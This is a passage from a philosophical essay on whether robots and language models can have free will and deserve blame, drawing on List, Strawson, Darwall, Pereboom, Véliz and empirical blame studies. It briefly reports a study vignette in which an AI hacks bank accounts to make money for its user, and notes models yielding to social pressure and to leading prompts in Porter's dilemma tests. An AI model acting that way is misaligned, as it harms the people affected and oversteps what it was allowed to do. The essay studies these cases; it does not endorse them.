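List doesn't discuss machines that blame each other, but his conditions have consequences for Pearl's sign. "You should have passed" relies on a counterfactual that links an action to its result, whereas List requires counterfactuals that link an intention to an action. A counterfactual about results can be true of things that have no free will. For instance, if the thermostat had turned on the heating an hour earlier, the room would be warm by now.

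List's counterfactuals also don't have to be spoken, so a robot that never talks could meet all three of his conditions for free will. On his view, saying "you should have" isn't enough to establish free will either, because a robot that meets none of the conditions could repeat the phrase.

The talk could still provide evidence. Suppose robots adjusted their passing after complaints, and observers could predict the adjustments only by assuming the robots understood the complaints and wanted to score. The observers would then have a reason to explain the robots' behaviour in terms of choice. But they would have just as good a reason if silent robots adapted equally well to their own mistakes.

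### Voyager and an imagined drone

Frank Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, applies these conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, asks whether such agents have "functional" free will, which does not depend on whether physics is deterministic. He considers Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he said that both seem to meet all three conditions, and that we must assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them.

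Voyager is the more useful case because it is a real system. *Voyager* (2023) contrasts it with planners that break a given task into subgoals by following Minecraft recipes. Voyager instead has an automatic curriculum, driven by what the paper calls curiosity, which lets it explore without a fixed task. Asking what it is currently trying to obtain can therefore help an observer explain why it is digging.

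This is a good reason to describe Voyager as pursuing goals, but it doesn't show that the description is indispensable. Voyager's developers know how the curriculum produces tasks, and they can explain a particular task by what went into the language model. They could test List's condition of control more directly by replacing only the current task and seeing whether Voyager's actions changed to match in a range of surroundings. The drone can't provide this kind of evidence because Martela made it up, so it has whatever abilities he gives it.

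Martela has said different things about who is responsible for what an AI system does. In the university's statement, he said that moral responsibility "may move" from the developer to the AI agent. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he said that his view makes it more possible to blame an AI system and teach it to correct itself, but that the developer still has the main responsibility. He compared the system to a dog that attacks a child. We scold and train the dog, and we also hold its owner responsible. If the comparison is right, it can make sense to tell a machine "you should have" even when a human deserves the moral blame.

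### Language models that revise their moral judgments

Morgan Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, looked for free will in language models' answers to moral dilemmas. Porter's definition also comes from Dennett, but it emphasises responsiveness to reasons, or the ability to adjust a decision in response to new information or an inconsistency.

Porter told four models about a self-driving car that must either hit two pedestrians or veer off a cliff and kill its passenger. The models rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to 100 and chose one. All four sacrificed the passenger. Porter then made the passenger the model's mother, and all four hit the pedestrians instead. Next, Porter added pedestrians until each model was willing to sacrifice its mother, and repeated this with friends pleading with the model. Finally, Porter asked the models to review their decisions for inconsistencies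 and recalibrate their moral framework if they thought it necessary.

| | ChatGPT-4 | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at which it sacrificed its mother | 8 | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| The same, with friends pleading | 10 | 5 | 500 | 30 |
| Found inconsistencies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disagreed with earlier decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proposed to recalibrate | Yes | Yes | No | No |

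Porter concludes that the models showed key features of compatibilist free will, and says language models have a greater capacity for moral agency than dogs do. Except in one tie, the models chose the outcome they had rated higher. This is some evidence of consistency. But List would require the ratings to control the choice, and the result doesn't show that they did, because each model produced both. A few of the ratings were below −100, the bottom of the scale.

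The final review is weak evidence that the models respond to reasons. Porter asked them to look for inconsistencies, and a model that went along with requests would have reported some whether or not they mattered. Porter describes no comparison in which models reviewed consistent decisions or were given a bad argument for changing their decisions. A model that responds to reasons should keep its decisions in both cases. Porter also doesn't report whether the two models that proposed to recalibrate chose differently when given the same dilemmas again.

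The earlier stages are more informative. Each model changed its decision as the number of lives at stake rose, which is a relevant reason to change it. But all four also let more pedestrians die when friends pleaded with them. Porter reports that on review the models recognised that social pressure had unduly influenced them. If they were right, they had responded to something that was not a good reason, and their later admission doesn't show that they would resist it next time.

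### Does List confuse autonomy with responsibility?

In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran object to List's view. They say his conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to choose and adapt without a human intervening at the time. They fear that if people call this free will, companies will escape blame by saying the system decided.

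They propose three levels, the first of which is functional autonomy. A self-driving car has it because it pursues fixed goals flexibly. The second level, strong free will, also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. They argue that this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, because a being that feels nothing can't care about values. The third level, moral responsibility, also requires sensitivity to norms and reflection on reasons. They place all current AI systems at the first level.

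Critics who say that List confuses free will with responsibility are being unfair, since he explicitly says that responsibility requires more. His view also doesn't excuse companies, because a system can have free will in his sense without being responsible for anything, and, as the example of the dog shows, blaming the system doesn't excuse its owner. But the critics' concern about how people will use the words is reasonable, since a company's lawyer who says that a system acted of its own free will is unlikely to add List's qualifications.

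The critics also claim that List treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal force. But his condition of control is met only when high-level states, such as intentions, make the difference to an action.

The critics also appeal to the philosopher Robert Kane, who holds that free agents must be the ultimate source of their own goals, and they point out that a developer gave the machine its goals. In *Decision theory presupposes free will*, List sets aside as unrealistic the demand that agents control the entire history of their preferences. Human beings don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. But the critics require only that an agent be able to revise its values, as people sometimes do even though they didn't choose their first ones. List's conditions don't distinguish systems that can revise their values from systems that can't.

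The critics also cite experiments by Nahmias and colleagues which suggest that people ascribe free will to robots only if they think the robots can feel emotions such as guilt or pride. List can't dismiss such findings altogether by replying that popular opinion doesn't determine what free will is, because he defends his own definition partly by appealing to common sense and the courts.

A soccer robot that is told "you should have passed" and then passes more often has changed its tactics, but its only goal is still to win. The critics would be more impressed by a robot that was told "you shouldn't have injured him" and then made winning a lower priority. They would still deny that it had strong free will unless it could feel guilty about the injury.

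## The view that blame requires accountability between the parties

List's critics wanted a robot to be capable of guilt about injuring an opponent. Guilt also matters to philosophers who think that blame belongs to relationships in which people answer to each other. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) is the classic statement of this view. If a man treads on a woman's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it accidentally while trying to help her or out of contempt, but the contempt will make her resent him in a way that the accident won't.

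Strawson concludes that resentment responds to the attitude behind an action. People demand some goodwill from one another, or at least no ill will, and they resent those who disregard the demand. They make the same demand on behalf of others, which is why they feel indignant about wrongs done to strangers, and they make it of themselves, which is why they feel guilty. He calls these feelings reactive attitudes. He thinks that people who have one kind normally have all three, and that people stop making moral demands of someone who seems incapable of guilt or remorse.

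### Excuses, exemptions and management

People can stop resenting someone who injured them for two different kinds of reason. Excuses, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", show that the injury involved no ill will, but others can still demand goodwill from him. Exemptions, such as "he's only a child" or "he's having delusions", suggest that this demand doesn't apply to him, or doesn't fully apply. People then tend to adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. They can talk to him, but they can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

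Most people take the objective attitude to machines without thinking about it. A driver may swear at a car that won't start, but then she checks the battery. Pearl's coach is a harder case. If he only wants to change the priorities in the player's mind, his attitude is objective, however personal his words are.

Strawson would therefore not see better soccer as good evidence of blame. Philosophers he calls optimists justify blame by its good effects on behaviour. He agrees that blame has these effects but thinks they are the wrong sort of basis for it, because people who blame are expressing their attitudes, not just using a tool.

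He also denies that people ever exempt someone because determinism is true. Determinism, if true, applies to everyone, whereas exemptions are for people who can't take part in ordinary relationships. So "it's only a deterministic program" would not be a good reason to exempt a robot from blame. A better reason would be that the robot can't understand or care about the demand for goodwill.

### What a demand assumes about its hearer

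Stephen Darwall's *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007) explains what the demand involves. Suppose someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. He would then have the same reason to act as any bystander who could help, and a grimace might be enough to convey it. Or you could demand that he move because it's your foot. He can accept this reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand and that you may complain if he ignores it.

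Darwall imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet, and treats this rule as more important than anything else, but denies that anyone is entitled to demand this of him. He follows the rule without being accountable to anybody for it. A robot with a built-in rule against stepping on feet could be just as careful, but this would not show that it recognised anyone's right to complain.

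Advice assumes much less than blame does about the person who hears it. You can tell someone to take her medicine and add "trust me" without assuming that she could ever see why it is good for her. But if you hold her responsible for ignoring a demand, you assume that she can recognise the demand as valid and comply for that reason. Darwall gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. The sergeant may warn him that disobedience will put him in detention, but she must distinguish holding him to the order from merely frightening him into obeying. If she would blame him for refusing, she assumes that he could see for himself that he was to blame.

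On this view, "you should have passed" can be advice to anything that learns from it, but as blame it presupposes that the hearer can hold itself to the demand. Darwall thinks the speaker must be able to do this too, because making a demand commits the speaker to a relationship in which each side can hold the other accountable. A robot that blamed its teammates would therefore have to see itself as open to the same complaints, which it wouldn't need to do if it only classified their errors.

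The authority to demand a pass could come from being on the same team. Darwall observes that people usually have no standing to demand that others reason logically, but that two people working out together what to believe do have that standing, because they have taken on a common goal. Soccer robots also have a common goal, but their engineers gave it to them, and it isn't obvious that this counts as taking it on.

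### Blame as a move in a conversation

In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, Michael McKenna (2019) compares blame to a reply in a conversation. Someone acts in a way that seems to show a lack of regard for others (what he calls the moral contribution). Another person responds with resentment or indignation (the moral address). The person blamed then offers a reply, such as an apology, an excuse or a defiant admission (the moral account).

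Blame can be expressed without words. In McKenna's example, Daphne hears her friend Leslie make a remark about Hispanics that Daphne takes to be racist. Daphne then leaves Leslie out of a lunch with a Hispanic friend of theirs. Leslie can understand this as blame only because the three of them usually have lunch together.

McKenna also thinks that blame has to be able to hurt. It can disrupt a person's social life, limit her freedom to live as she pleases, and upset her. He concedes that these harms aren't justified just because blame is a fitting reply, and argues that wrongdoers may simply deserve them. A soccer robot benched by its teammates loses the chance to play, but it is harmed only if it has interests that this sets back.

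### Two robots and a missed pass

A robot surrounded by defenders shoots and misses while a teammate stands unmarked on the wing. The teammate sends it the message "you should have passed".

Suppose first that the winger's "you should have" is a fault message. The shooter's software responds by lowering the priority of shooting from similar positions. If the shooter reports that a defender was blocking its camera, the winger's software records a visibility problem instead of a tactical one. The robots have diagnosed a failure, but neither has anything to forgive. Their engineers could replace the sentence with an error code to the same effect.

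Now suppose that the winger is making a demand. It expects the shooter to take its teammates into account, and it stops passing to the shooter until it gets an answer. The shooter could reply in several ways:

- *An excuse.* "A defender was blocking my camera." If this is true, the shot showed no disregard for the winger, which should drop its complaint even though the shooter may need a better camera.
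- *An apology.* "I saw you, but I wanted to score myself. I'll pass next time." For Strawson, someone who asks for forgiveness admits that his attitude was one that others could properly resent, and renounces it. Darwall adds that he thereby accepts the other's authority to hold him responsible.
- *A refusal.* "You never pass to me either" challenges the winger's right to complain. "I don't owe you anything" denies that there was a valid demand in the first place.

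An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of message by giving the winger two shooters. One has an unreliable camera and the other is selfish, but both are equally likely to fail to pass to an unmarked teammate in the next game. A winger that responds only to results should treat them alike and send the ball elsewhere, while a winger that blames should hold the missed passes against only the selfish one. If the winger doesn't distinguish between them, its "you should have" is probably just a fault message. Even if it does, a programmer may simply have written a rule that classifies the shooters' replies and turns passing on or off.

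The test also requires a shooter that can be selfish. If every robot's only goal is for the team to win, a robot can be mistaken, badly positioned or broken, but it can't put its own glory ahead of its teammates. Pearl's soccer robots might then have almost no reason to resent each other, even when they have many faults to correct.

### Could a machine without feelings blame?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets aside the causal sense of blame, in which a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour. Many programs can already assign this kind of blame by finding the cause of a failure. Philosophers disagree about what else is involved when one person blames another, and their answers have different implications for machines.

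Some hold that blame is a judgement. J. J. C. Smart compared praising and dispraising people to grading apples, and thought that blaming someone adds the claim that they are responsible. Pamela Hieronymi has described blame as the judgement that someone has shown ill will. A machine without feelings could blame in this way if it could make such judgements and not just print them. But a criminal may recognise that his partner did wrong and admire his skill instead of blaming him. A robot that kept an accurate list of its selfish teammates but treated them exactly as before also seems not to blame them.

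R. Jay Wallace thinks blame requires an emotion such as resentment, indignation or guilt, so on his view a machine without feelings could not blame anyone. George Sher objects that we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything about him. Defenders of the emotional theory can reply that we then only judge Nero blameworthy, or that someone can be angry without feeling angry at that moment. But people who are angry without noticing it are still able to feel anger, so the second reply gives little support to the idea that a machine that never feels anger could blame. This is true even if the machine has a state that works like anger, for instance by making it confront a wrongdoer and calm down after an apology.

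T. M. Scanlon's account is easier for a machine to satisfy. He holds that to blame someone is to judge that he has damaged your relationship with him, and to change your attitudes and intentions towards him accordingly. The winger comes close to this when it stops passing to the selfish shooter. But a network router also stops using a connection that keeps failing, without blaming anyone. The robots would need a record of who completes passes and also a relationship, with expectations on both sides, that selfishness can damage. Wallace objects that Scanlon's account leaves out what makes a response blame. Sher points out that we can blame a stranger who steals our car, although we have no prior relationship with him. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship with one another, but whether a robot is a rational agent is part of the question.

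Other philosophers identify blame with protest. Angela Smith argues that a change in attitude of the kind Scanlon describes counts as blame only if it serves as a protest, and that protest requires no particular emotion. A robot without feelings might therefore be able to protest on someone else's behalf, for example by objecting to a nurse's rough treatment of a patient. The robot would have to be challenging the treatment as unacceptable, not just reacting to it as a burglar alarm reacts to a break-in. Critics of the theory doubt that protest can be explained without relying on the idea of blame.

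Only the emotional theory rules out blame by a machine simply because the machine has no feelings. The others rule it out if the machine can't judge someone's will, have a relationship or object to how someone is treated, depending on the theory. These abilities are harder to recognise than a correct use of "you should have".

### What would give a machine standing to blame

A person can deserve blame from some people but not from others. If a habitual liar tells a friend off for lying, the friend may reply, "Who are you to blame me?" The friend can accept that the lie was wrong and still deny that the liar is in a position to complain, or in philosophers' terms, that the liar has standing. Someone can also lack standing because he was complicit, like an officer who blames a soldier for carrying out the officer's order, or because the matter is none of his business.

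A machine that can't be held to account is not exactly a hypocrite, because it isn't falling short of a standard it could have met. Whether it also lacks standing to blame depends on why hypocrites lose theirs. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argue that a hypocrite rejects the equality of persons, and that this equality gives people the right to blame each other. A machine that could blame people, but that nobody could blame in return, would have an even more one-sided relationship with them, although it would not have chosen this.

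Patrick Todd thinks a hypocrite lacks standing to blame others because he isn't committed to the rule he appeals to. If conduct can show commitment, a robot that always passes to unmarked teammates is in a good position to complain about one that doesn't. Language models may do worse by this measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If a model condemns a lie in one conversation and defends the same lie in the next, a user could reasonably ask what it is committed to.

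Wallace says that anyone who blames others commits himself to examining his own conduct. Engineers could build a winger that searches its own record for missed passes before complaining and accepts the same complaint from its teammates. This would remove the double standard, but it would not show whether the winger had accepted responsibility or only applied a rule consistently.

A machine can also convey someone else's demands. An automatic system issues parking fines on the city's authority, and a driver who objects has to take it up with the city. A robot referee could penalise a player in the same way. People can take such a demand seriously without thinking that the machine has any standing of its own.

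*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that artificial systems can't have the standing that blame requires. In conversation, people keep track of what they and others have committed themselves to, much as players keep score. People can assess what a language model writes, but the model doesn't keep score itself. Soccer robots could store a list of each other's promises and complaints, so for the argument to hold, keeping score must involve more than storing a record. Presumably, a robot would also have to treat its own entries as binding. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) similarly holds that norms apply to the output of language models, although the models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility. If so, a user can call a model's reproach unfair without having anyone to blame for it.

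Apologies raise the same difficulty. When a station loudspeaker apologises for a late train, passengers can at least complain to the railway company. A language model that writes "I'm sorry, I should have checked" may keep no memory of the exchange. If so, List's worry about short-lived agents applies to the apology as well as to the blame, because nothing that remembers the promise implied by the apology will be there to keep it. Better memory would solve that problem, but if Darwall is right about what apologies do, the model would still have to accept the user's authority to complain.

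### How people blame machines

People do blame machines when researchers ask them to. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, analysed answers from 513 American participants, who each read one version of a story about a farm where "Jarvis" uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The story ended in one of two ways: a dry season left many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

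Knowledge mattered far more than the kind of agent. Participants thought it was wrong to pollute knowingly, and they judged the robot's action about as wrong as the human's. They blamed the robot somewhat less in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. Stuart and Kneer also checked whether participants meant literally that the robot knew. They offered weaker options, including "knew" in quotation marks and "had information", but participants didn't prefer these for the robot any more than for the human.

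Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suspect that after a real disaster people look for a human who is responsible, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation. They also warn that if robots learned from human blame, and people blamed them less for more harmful actions, the robots might learn to take greater risks with people's safety.

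*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) asked 50 people about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the AI (16.1 on average) and without the user (38.3), so they thought the AI had made more of a difference.

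A second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose both the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

When the user had ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user much more, yet their counterfactual estimates for the user and the AI did not differ significantly. They evidently assigned blame according to who chose to break the law, not who made the bigger difference to the outcome.

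This doesn't mean that people generally prefer to blame machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants held the human more responsible than they had held the AI for the same act. Other experiments have had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), which studies how mock jurors assign fault, cites one study in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and another in which they blamed the automated driver less when it and a human had both made mistakes. It also rightly separates moral blame from financial responsibility, since a juror who blames a machine still has to decide who will pay the victim.

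Ratings of blame are hard to interpret because "blame" has more than one meaning. A participant who gives an AI 78 out of 100 may resent it, or may mean only that it caused the harm, as when we blame a hurricane. Knowledge and choice affected the ratings, which suggests that participants had more than causation in mind. But the ratings do not show that participants expected the machine to explain itself, or would have forgiven it if it had apologised.

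### Does treating a machine as accountable make it so?

Stuart and Kneer accept that people could be wrong to blame machines. They add that the practice would still gain moral and legal significance if it became widespread, because blame is a social phenomenon. A legislature could give machines a legal status whatever they were like, but this would not enable them to recognise a demand.

People can also fail to recognise an accountable person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Vanessa Carbonell's idea of claimant injustice, in which prejudice prevents others from hearing a marginalised person's complaint as a moral claim. The person has been wronged and is able to object, even if nobody around her treats her as someone who can. If people can make this mistake, they can presumably also see accountability where there is none.

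Followers of Strawson need to use this comparison carefully, because he held that our reactive attitudes as a whole neither need nor permit an outside justification. He did leave plenty of room for criticism within the practice, so people who came to resent and forgive robots as they do one another could still be shown to be mistaken. A woman who resents a robot for pushing her, and then learns that it can't register anyone's objections, has the same kind of reason to stop resenting it as if she had learned that a man who pushed her was delusional. People's resentment and forgiveness would therefore have to persist once they understood well what the robot can do. If they did persist, a Strawsonian would have little reason to deny that the robot was accountable, though anyone who thinks responsibility requires consciousness would still object.

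Some philosophers think there is already a case for blaming AI systems. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue that we have a reason to blame them, though stronger reasons may count against it, because doing so can serve some of the important functions of blaming people. Strawson's complaint about the optimists applies here, since the usefulness of blaming a machine doesn't show that it deserves blame. In a paper with Peter Schulte, they answer that complaint more directly by arguing that the behaviour of AI systems can show the quality of their will, which is what resentment responds to. But they claim only that such systems are blameworthy in the "attributability" sense, meaning roughly that an action reflects badly on the agent. Selfish behaviour could reflect badly on a robot in this sense even if the robot couldn't understand a complaint about it.

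Accountability may also come gradually. Strawson notes that parents can't treat a young child as fully responsible or as merely something to manage. They scold her before she can fully answer for her actions, and this practice gradually becomes real accountability as she grows up. Robots that exchange "you should have passed" might be at a similar stage, but only if they were developing the abilities a child develops. One sign would be a robot beginning to object to its own selfish shots before any teammate complained, and to reject complaints it had good reason to think unfair.

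## Views on which no behaviour of a computer would be enough

A follower of Strawson would find it hard to dismiss a robot that objected to its own selfish shots, but other philosophers and scientists think free will or moral agency depends on something besides how a machine talks and plays. They variously require a choice that the past did not settle, the capacity to feel, a body that builds itself, or a particular physical structure. If any of these is necessary, robots that lacked it could reproach each other and play better soccer as a result, as Pearl imagined, without being free or deserving blame.

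### When the past settles every choice

The best-known case for incompatibilism is Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* gives a short version: if determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything we do, and since neither is up to us, what we do isn't up to us either. A longer version shows how the lack of choice carries over from the past and the laws to an action, such as a robot in a deterministic world shooting instead of passing.

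1. The state of the world in the remote past and the laws of nature together entail that the robot shoots.
2. So it is a necessary truth that if the past was as it was, then if the laws are as they are, the robot shoots. Nobody has a choice about necessary truths.
3. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
4. So nobody has a choice about whether, given the laws, the robot shoots.
5. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
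6. So nobody has a choice about whether the robot shoots.

Steps 4 and 6 rely on what *The Consequence Argument* calls a transfer of powerlessness. If nobody has a choice about one truth, and nobody has a choice about whether a second truth follows from it, then nobody has a choice about the second.

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to this rule. Suppose that nobody tossed a coin, although someone could have. Nobody had a choice about it not landing heads, because nobody could have made it land heads, and the same goes for tails. By the rule, nobody had a choice about it landing neither heads nor tails. But someone could have changed that by tossing it. According to *How to Make Beta Better*, van Inwagen responded by revising what it means to have no choice. On the usual repair, people have no choice about a truth only if nothing they could have done *might* have made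 it false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so the counterexample fails. But the repair also makes the premises stronger, because they now require that nothing anyone could have done might have been accompanied by a different past or different laws.

Compatibilists can reject those premises. David Lewis accepted that if someone in a deterministic world had acted otherwise, a law would have been broken shortly beforehand, but he denied that that person would have broken it. Pearl's procedure involves imagining a similar break, but this doesn't show that the robot was able to pass. The argument therefore challenges compatibilists without refuting them, since the two sides still disagree about what "able" means.

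The argument also applies to people. If determinism is true of everything, no footballer who shot could have passed instead. An incompatibilist who thinks people are free must hold that some human decisions are undetermined, and explain why a robot's decisions couldn't be undetermined too. Engineers could connect a robot's software to a source of quantum noise. An observer couldn't tell this robot from one with a good deterministic substitute for the noise, so nothing the robot did would show whether its decisions were undetermined.

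Randomness may not help the robot anyway. In *Free Will: Real or Illusion* (2020), a debate with List, the philosopher Gregg Caruso asks what would happen if God rolled history back to just before an undetermined decision and replayed it. The person might decide differently although nothing about her had changed, which makes the decision look like luck. Engineers can run a similar test on a program by restoring a saved state. A deterministic robot would shoot every time, and a noisy one might pass in three replays out of ten. List replies that having several options is different from choosing at random, and that what matters is whether the agent intended what it did and the intention made the difference. If that answers Caruso's worry about people, it should also answer it for a robot with intentions.

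An incompatibilist would hold that a deterministic robot says something false when it blames a teammate for not passing, because the teammate couldn't have passed. The words could still improve the next play, since what a deterministic robot does depends on what it has heard. The same would be true of a human coach blaming a player in a deterministic world.

### Robots whose makers set their dispositions

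Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument seems to pose a greater problem for machines. He describes four versions of a case in which Professor Plum decides to murder Ms. White for selfish reasons. In each version Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed: he acts on his own desires, endorses them, responds to reasons, and can grasp moral reasons and control himself accordingly. The first three versions have rough counterparts in engineering.

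| Case | How Plum came to decide | Counterpart in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning more selfish | An operator changes its settings during play |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to be often selfish | Engineers build it with certain priorities |
| 3 | Strict training at home and in his community made him often selfish | It learns from rewards that engineers chose |
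| 4 | He is an ordinary man in a deterministic world | None, because every robot has a maker |

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and that nobody in a deterministic world is. Pereboom thinks Plum is excused in every case because factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

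Michael McKenna replies that Plum may be responsible even in Case 1, since he has everything that compatibilists ask for. The other reply is that the cases differ. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that in Case 1 Plum doesn't even decide. He compares Plum to a man in an example from Christopher Peacocke, whose intentions are read by a neurophysiologist who then produces the matching movements in his body. The man's arm moves as he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. Plum likewise sets out to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists settle the matter for him. Ordinary causes don't take over his deliberation in this way, even if they determine its outcome.

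This is a good reason to separate Case 1 from Case 4, and to say that an operator who takes over a robot mid-play is the one acting. But a robot normally runs without such interference, which puts it closer to Case 2, and Buckareff is undecided about that case. He mentions other philosophers who think the deciding factor there is that the agent carries out its maker's plan. That view would excuse fewer robots than one might expect, because engineers who reward a robot for goals may want a good teammate and get a selfish one, whose selfish shots carry out nobody's plan. Pereboom would not accept that the plan makes a difference, because he thinks Plum would be no more responsible if the manipulator were a machine that had come into existence by chance, with no designer.

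Defenders of robots can also make the parity reply that people, too, are made of mechanisms and shaped by others. Caruso agrees, and concludes that because who we are is a matter of luck, no human truly deserves praise or blame. List, who doesn't require agents to control their whole history, answers that a bank robber can be responsible for a robbery without being responsible for everything that led him to crime. The parity reply works against anyone who excuses robots merely because they have makers but still blames people, though it doesn't work against Caruso and Pereboom, who excuse both.

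If Pereboom is right, a robot's teammate wouldn't deserve blame when the robot tells it "you should have passed". The engineers wouldn't deserve blame either, because in a deterministic world factors beyond their control determined their decisions as well.

### Machines that feel nothing

In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) asks whether an algorithm can be a moral agent, leaving aside the question of free will. She adapts the zombies of philosophy of mind, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people and behave like them but have no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise without feeling pleasure, pain or guilt. She argues that it wouldn't be a moral agent.

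Véliz argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, and that a reason has to matter to the one who acts on it. If a robot carries a woman's shopping, the strain in her arms is not a reason for the robot, which has no idea what aching arms feel like. It is only following an instruction. If she asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie has never felt pain, it is doubtful that it steps back because of her pain. Véliz thinks a moral agent must have felt enough to have a sense of what pain and pleasure are like, though it need not have felt every kind of pain. In her view, the "values" of a machine without that sense are just items on a list with numbers attached.

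On this view, a robot's "you should have passed" can be accurate and useful, but it isn't real blame, because the speaker can't care about the wrong and the listener can't have acted from ill will. Human beings are still moral agents, although Véliz doubts that psychopaths fully are. A perfect simulation of a person, or a molecule-for-molecule copy, would not be a moral agent if it felt nothing. But she allows that sentient robots may one day have values of their own, and suspects that they would need bodies like ours.

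Some of Véliz's evidence concerns what algorithms could do in 2021. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but the language models that Porter tested changed their decisions as the number of lives at stake rose. She also warns that a program told not to make people cry would not vaccinate children, and that no list of exceptions would be complete. That is a problem for programs that follow written rules, but a system that learned from examples might handle vaccination well. Neither point affects her central claim, which is about what the system lacks, however well it behaves.

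Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the claim that moral agency requires consciousness. Much of what moral agency requires doesn't seem to involve feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard, without any conscious experience of doing so. Semler argues that an agent could know that people in pain want it to stop, know how pain affects them, and treat this as a reason to help, while lacking only the knowledge of how pain feels. People often understand moral matters without knowing how the experience involved feels. Those who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters, and we can see that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine its suffering.

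These examples don't quite refute Véliz, because everyone in them has felt something, and a person may grasp the octopus's suffering by extending what she knows of her own. Semler concedes that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the case is partly speculative. Semler also concedes that philosophers who base responsibility on emotions will remain unpersuaded. But Véliz still needs to explain why a little first-hand pain should enable someone to understand the whole of morality when any amount of knowledge about pain would not, so her requirement is plausible but unproven.

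Critics can also object that nobody could apply the requirement that an agent must feel before we may blame it. If a person and a zombie, which feels nothing, behave identically, we can't tell from their behaviour which one we may blame. Véliz grants that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but says the same of rocks, and puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms are sentient. The comparison with rocks becomes less convincing the more a machine behaves like us. Other people's brains are like ours, which gives us a further reason to think they feel, but that tells us little about a machine built differently. The objection therefore gives us a reason to withhold judgement about such a machine instead of declaring it a zombie. It doesn't show that feeling is unnecessary for blame, because whether a machine feels can matter even if nobody can find out.

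Like List's critics, Véliz worries that blaming machines will let their makers escape blame. She adds that locking up a robot that values nothing would punish no one.

### Robots that don't build themselves

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, the biologist Keith Farnsworth (2017) proposes a condition that is easier to check, which is that control over an agent must come from within. Otherwise, he argues, the agent has no definite self to have free will. He finds this independence in "Kantian wholes", systems whose parts each depend on the whole for their existence. The standard example is a bacterium, which turns raw materials into the molecules it consists of, and those molecules drive the reactions that make more of them. A Mars rover can steer itself around a rock, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and gave it its goal, so Farnsworth regards it as an extension of ourselves,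 like a sophisticated hammer. He thinks the rover and its human design team together seem to meet the condition.

Farnsworth's other requirements are computational, and much of what they describe resembles Pearl's proposed software. The agent must model itself and its surroundings, predict the results of its possible responses, and choose among them by a goal that it generates internally. For "deep" free will, it must also choose among its lower goals in light of a higher one. Farnsworth thinks that computers could in principle do these calculations, and he doesn't require consciousness. So a soccer robot could reason about its options as well as any animal, but in his view its "you should have" would still be the output of a tool, which the people who built the team would use to correct their equipment.

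The parity reply has some force here, and Farnsworth concedes part of it. He accepts that human beings didn't choose their highest goal either, because it came from natural selection. He says we differ from the rover because our bodies construct themselves. He thinks this helps to answer Galen Strawson (the son of P. F. Strawson), who argued that nobody can be free without being the cause of himself. But an embryo doesn't choose what it grows into, so growing one's own body doesn't seem to be the self-creation Galen Strawson had in mind. And a patient doesn't become less free when surgeons give her an artificial heart that her body could never have made.

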